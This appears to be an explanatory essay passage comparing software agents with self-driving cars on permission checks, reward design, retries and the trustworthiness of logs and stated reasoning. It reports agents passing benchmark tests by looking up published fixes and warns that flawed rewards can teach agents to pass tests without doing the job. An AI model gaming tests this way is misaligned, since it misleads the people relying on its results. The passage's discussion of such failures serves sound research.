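Blocking an action is usually safer for a software agent than for a car. If the scaffold blocks an edit, the file stays as it was, and the agent can try something else or wait ten minutes for a person to answer. A car that rejects its planner's trajectory is still moving and needs a new trajectory immediately.

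A permission check can't catch every error, just as a distance rule can't protect a cyclist that the car's perception system misses. For example, a rule about which files an agent may edit can't catch a permitted edit that introduces a subtle bug.

### Driving logs, task rewards and second attempts

Reinforcement learning is more practical for software agents than for self-driving cars. A software agent can attempt the same repair many times in identical copies of a project and receive a reward whenever the tests pass. Driving logs record only what the human driver did, so a car needs a simulator with realistic roads and road users to try alternatives.

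The reward can still be wrong. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier version of their benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because the instructions left out a requirement, and others accepted incomplete ones. Some agents passed by finding the published fix online. An agent trained on such rewards could learn to pass the tests without doing the job, much as a car with a badly chosen reward could learn to pass too close to cyclists.

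Many software actions can also be undone or retried. Arjmandi ran each attempt in its own virtual machine, where a bad edit could do little harm, and Agentless can discard 39 of its 40 patches. A car can compare many trajectories before it moves, but it can drive only one. An agent can't take back an email or a payment, however, so actions like these need checks beforehand, as driving does.

Retries have limited benefit because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Kimi-Researcher answered 26.9% of the exam questions correctly on one attempt. With four attempts, it answered 40.17% correctly at least once. If every question were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, that figure would be 1 − 0.731⁴ ≈ 71%. A user would also need to know which of the four answers was right.

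### Readable text and hidden causes

Agents do much of their work in text, so an engineer can read which files an agent opened, which commands it ran and what they returned. This text is a reliable record of what happened, like the log of Uber's car in Tempe.

The agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence. Kimi-Researcher writes a thought alongside each action, but as with the driving model ORION, the meaning of that text may not have caused the action. Fan and colleagues showed that a written plan changes how long agents work and how often they check their edits. To test whether a particular line of the plan caused an edit, researchers would have to change that line and let the agent continue from the same point.
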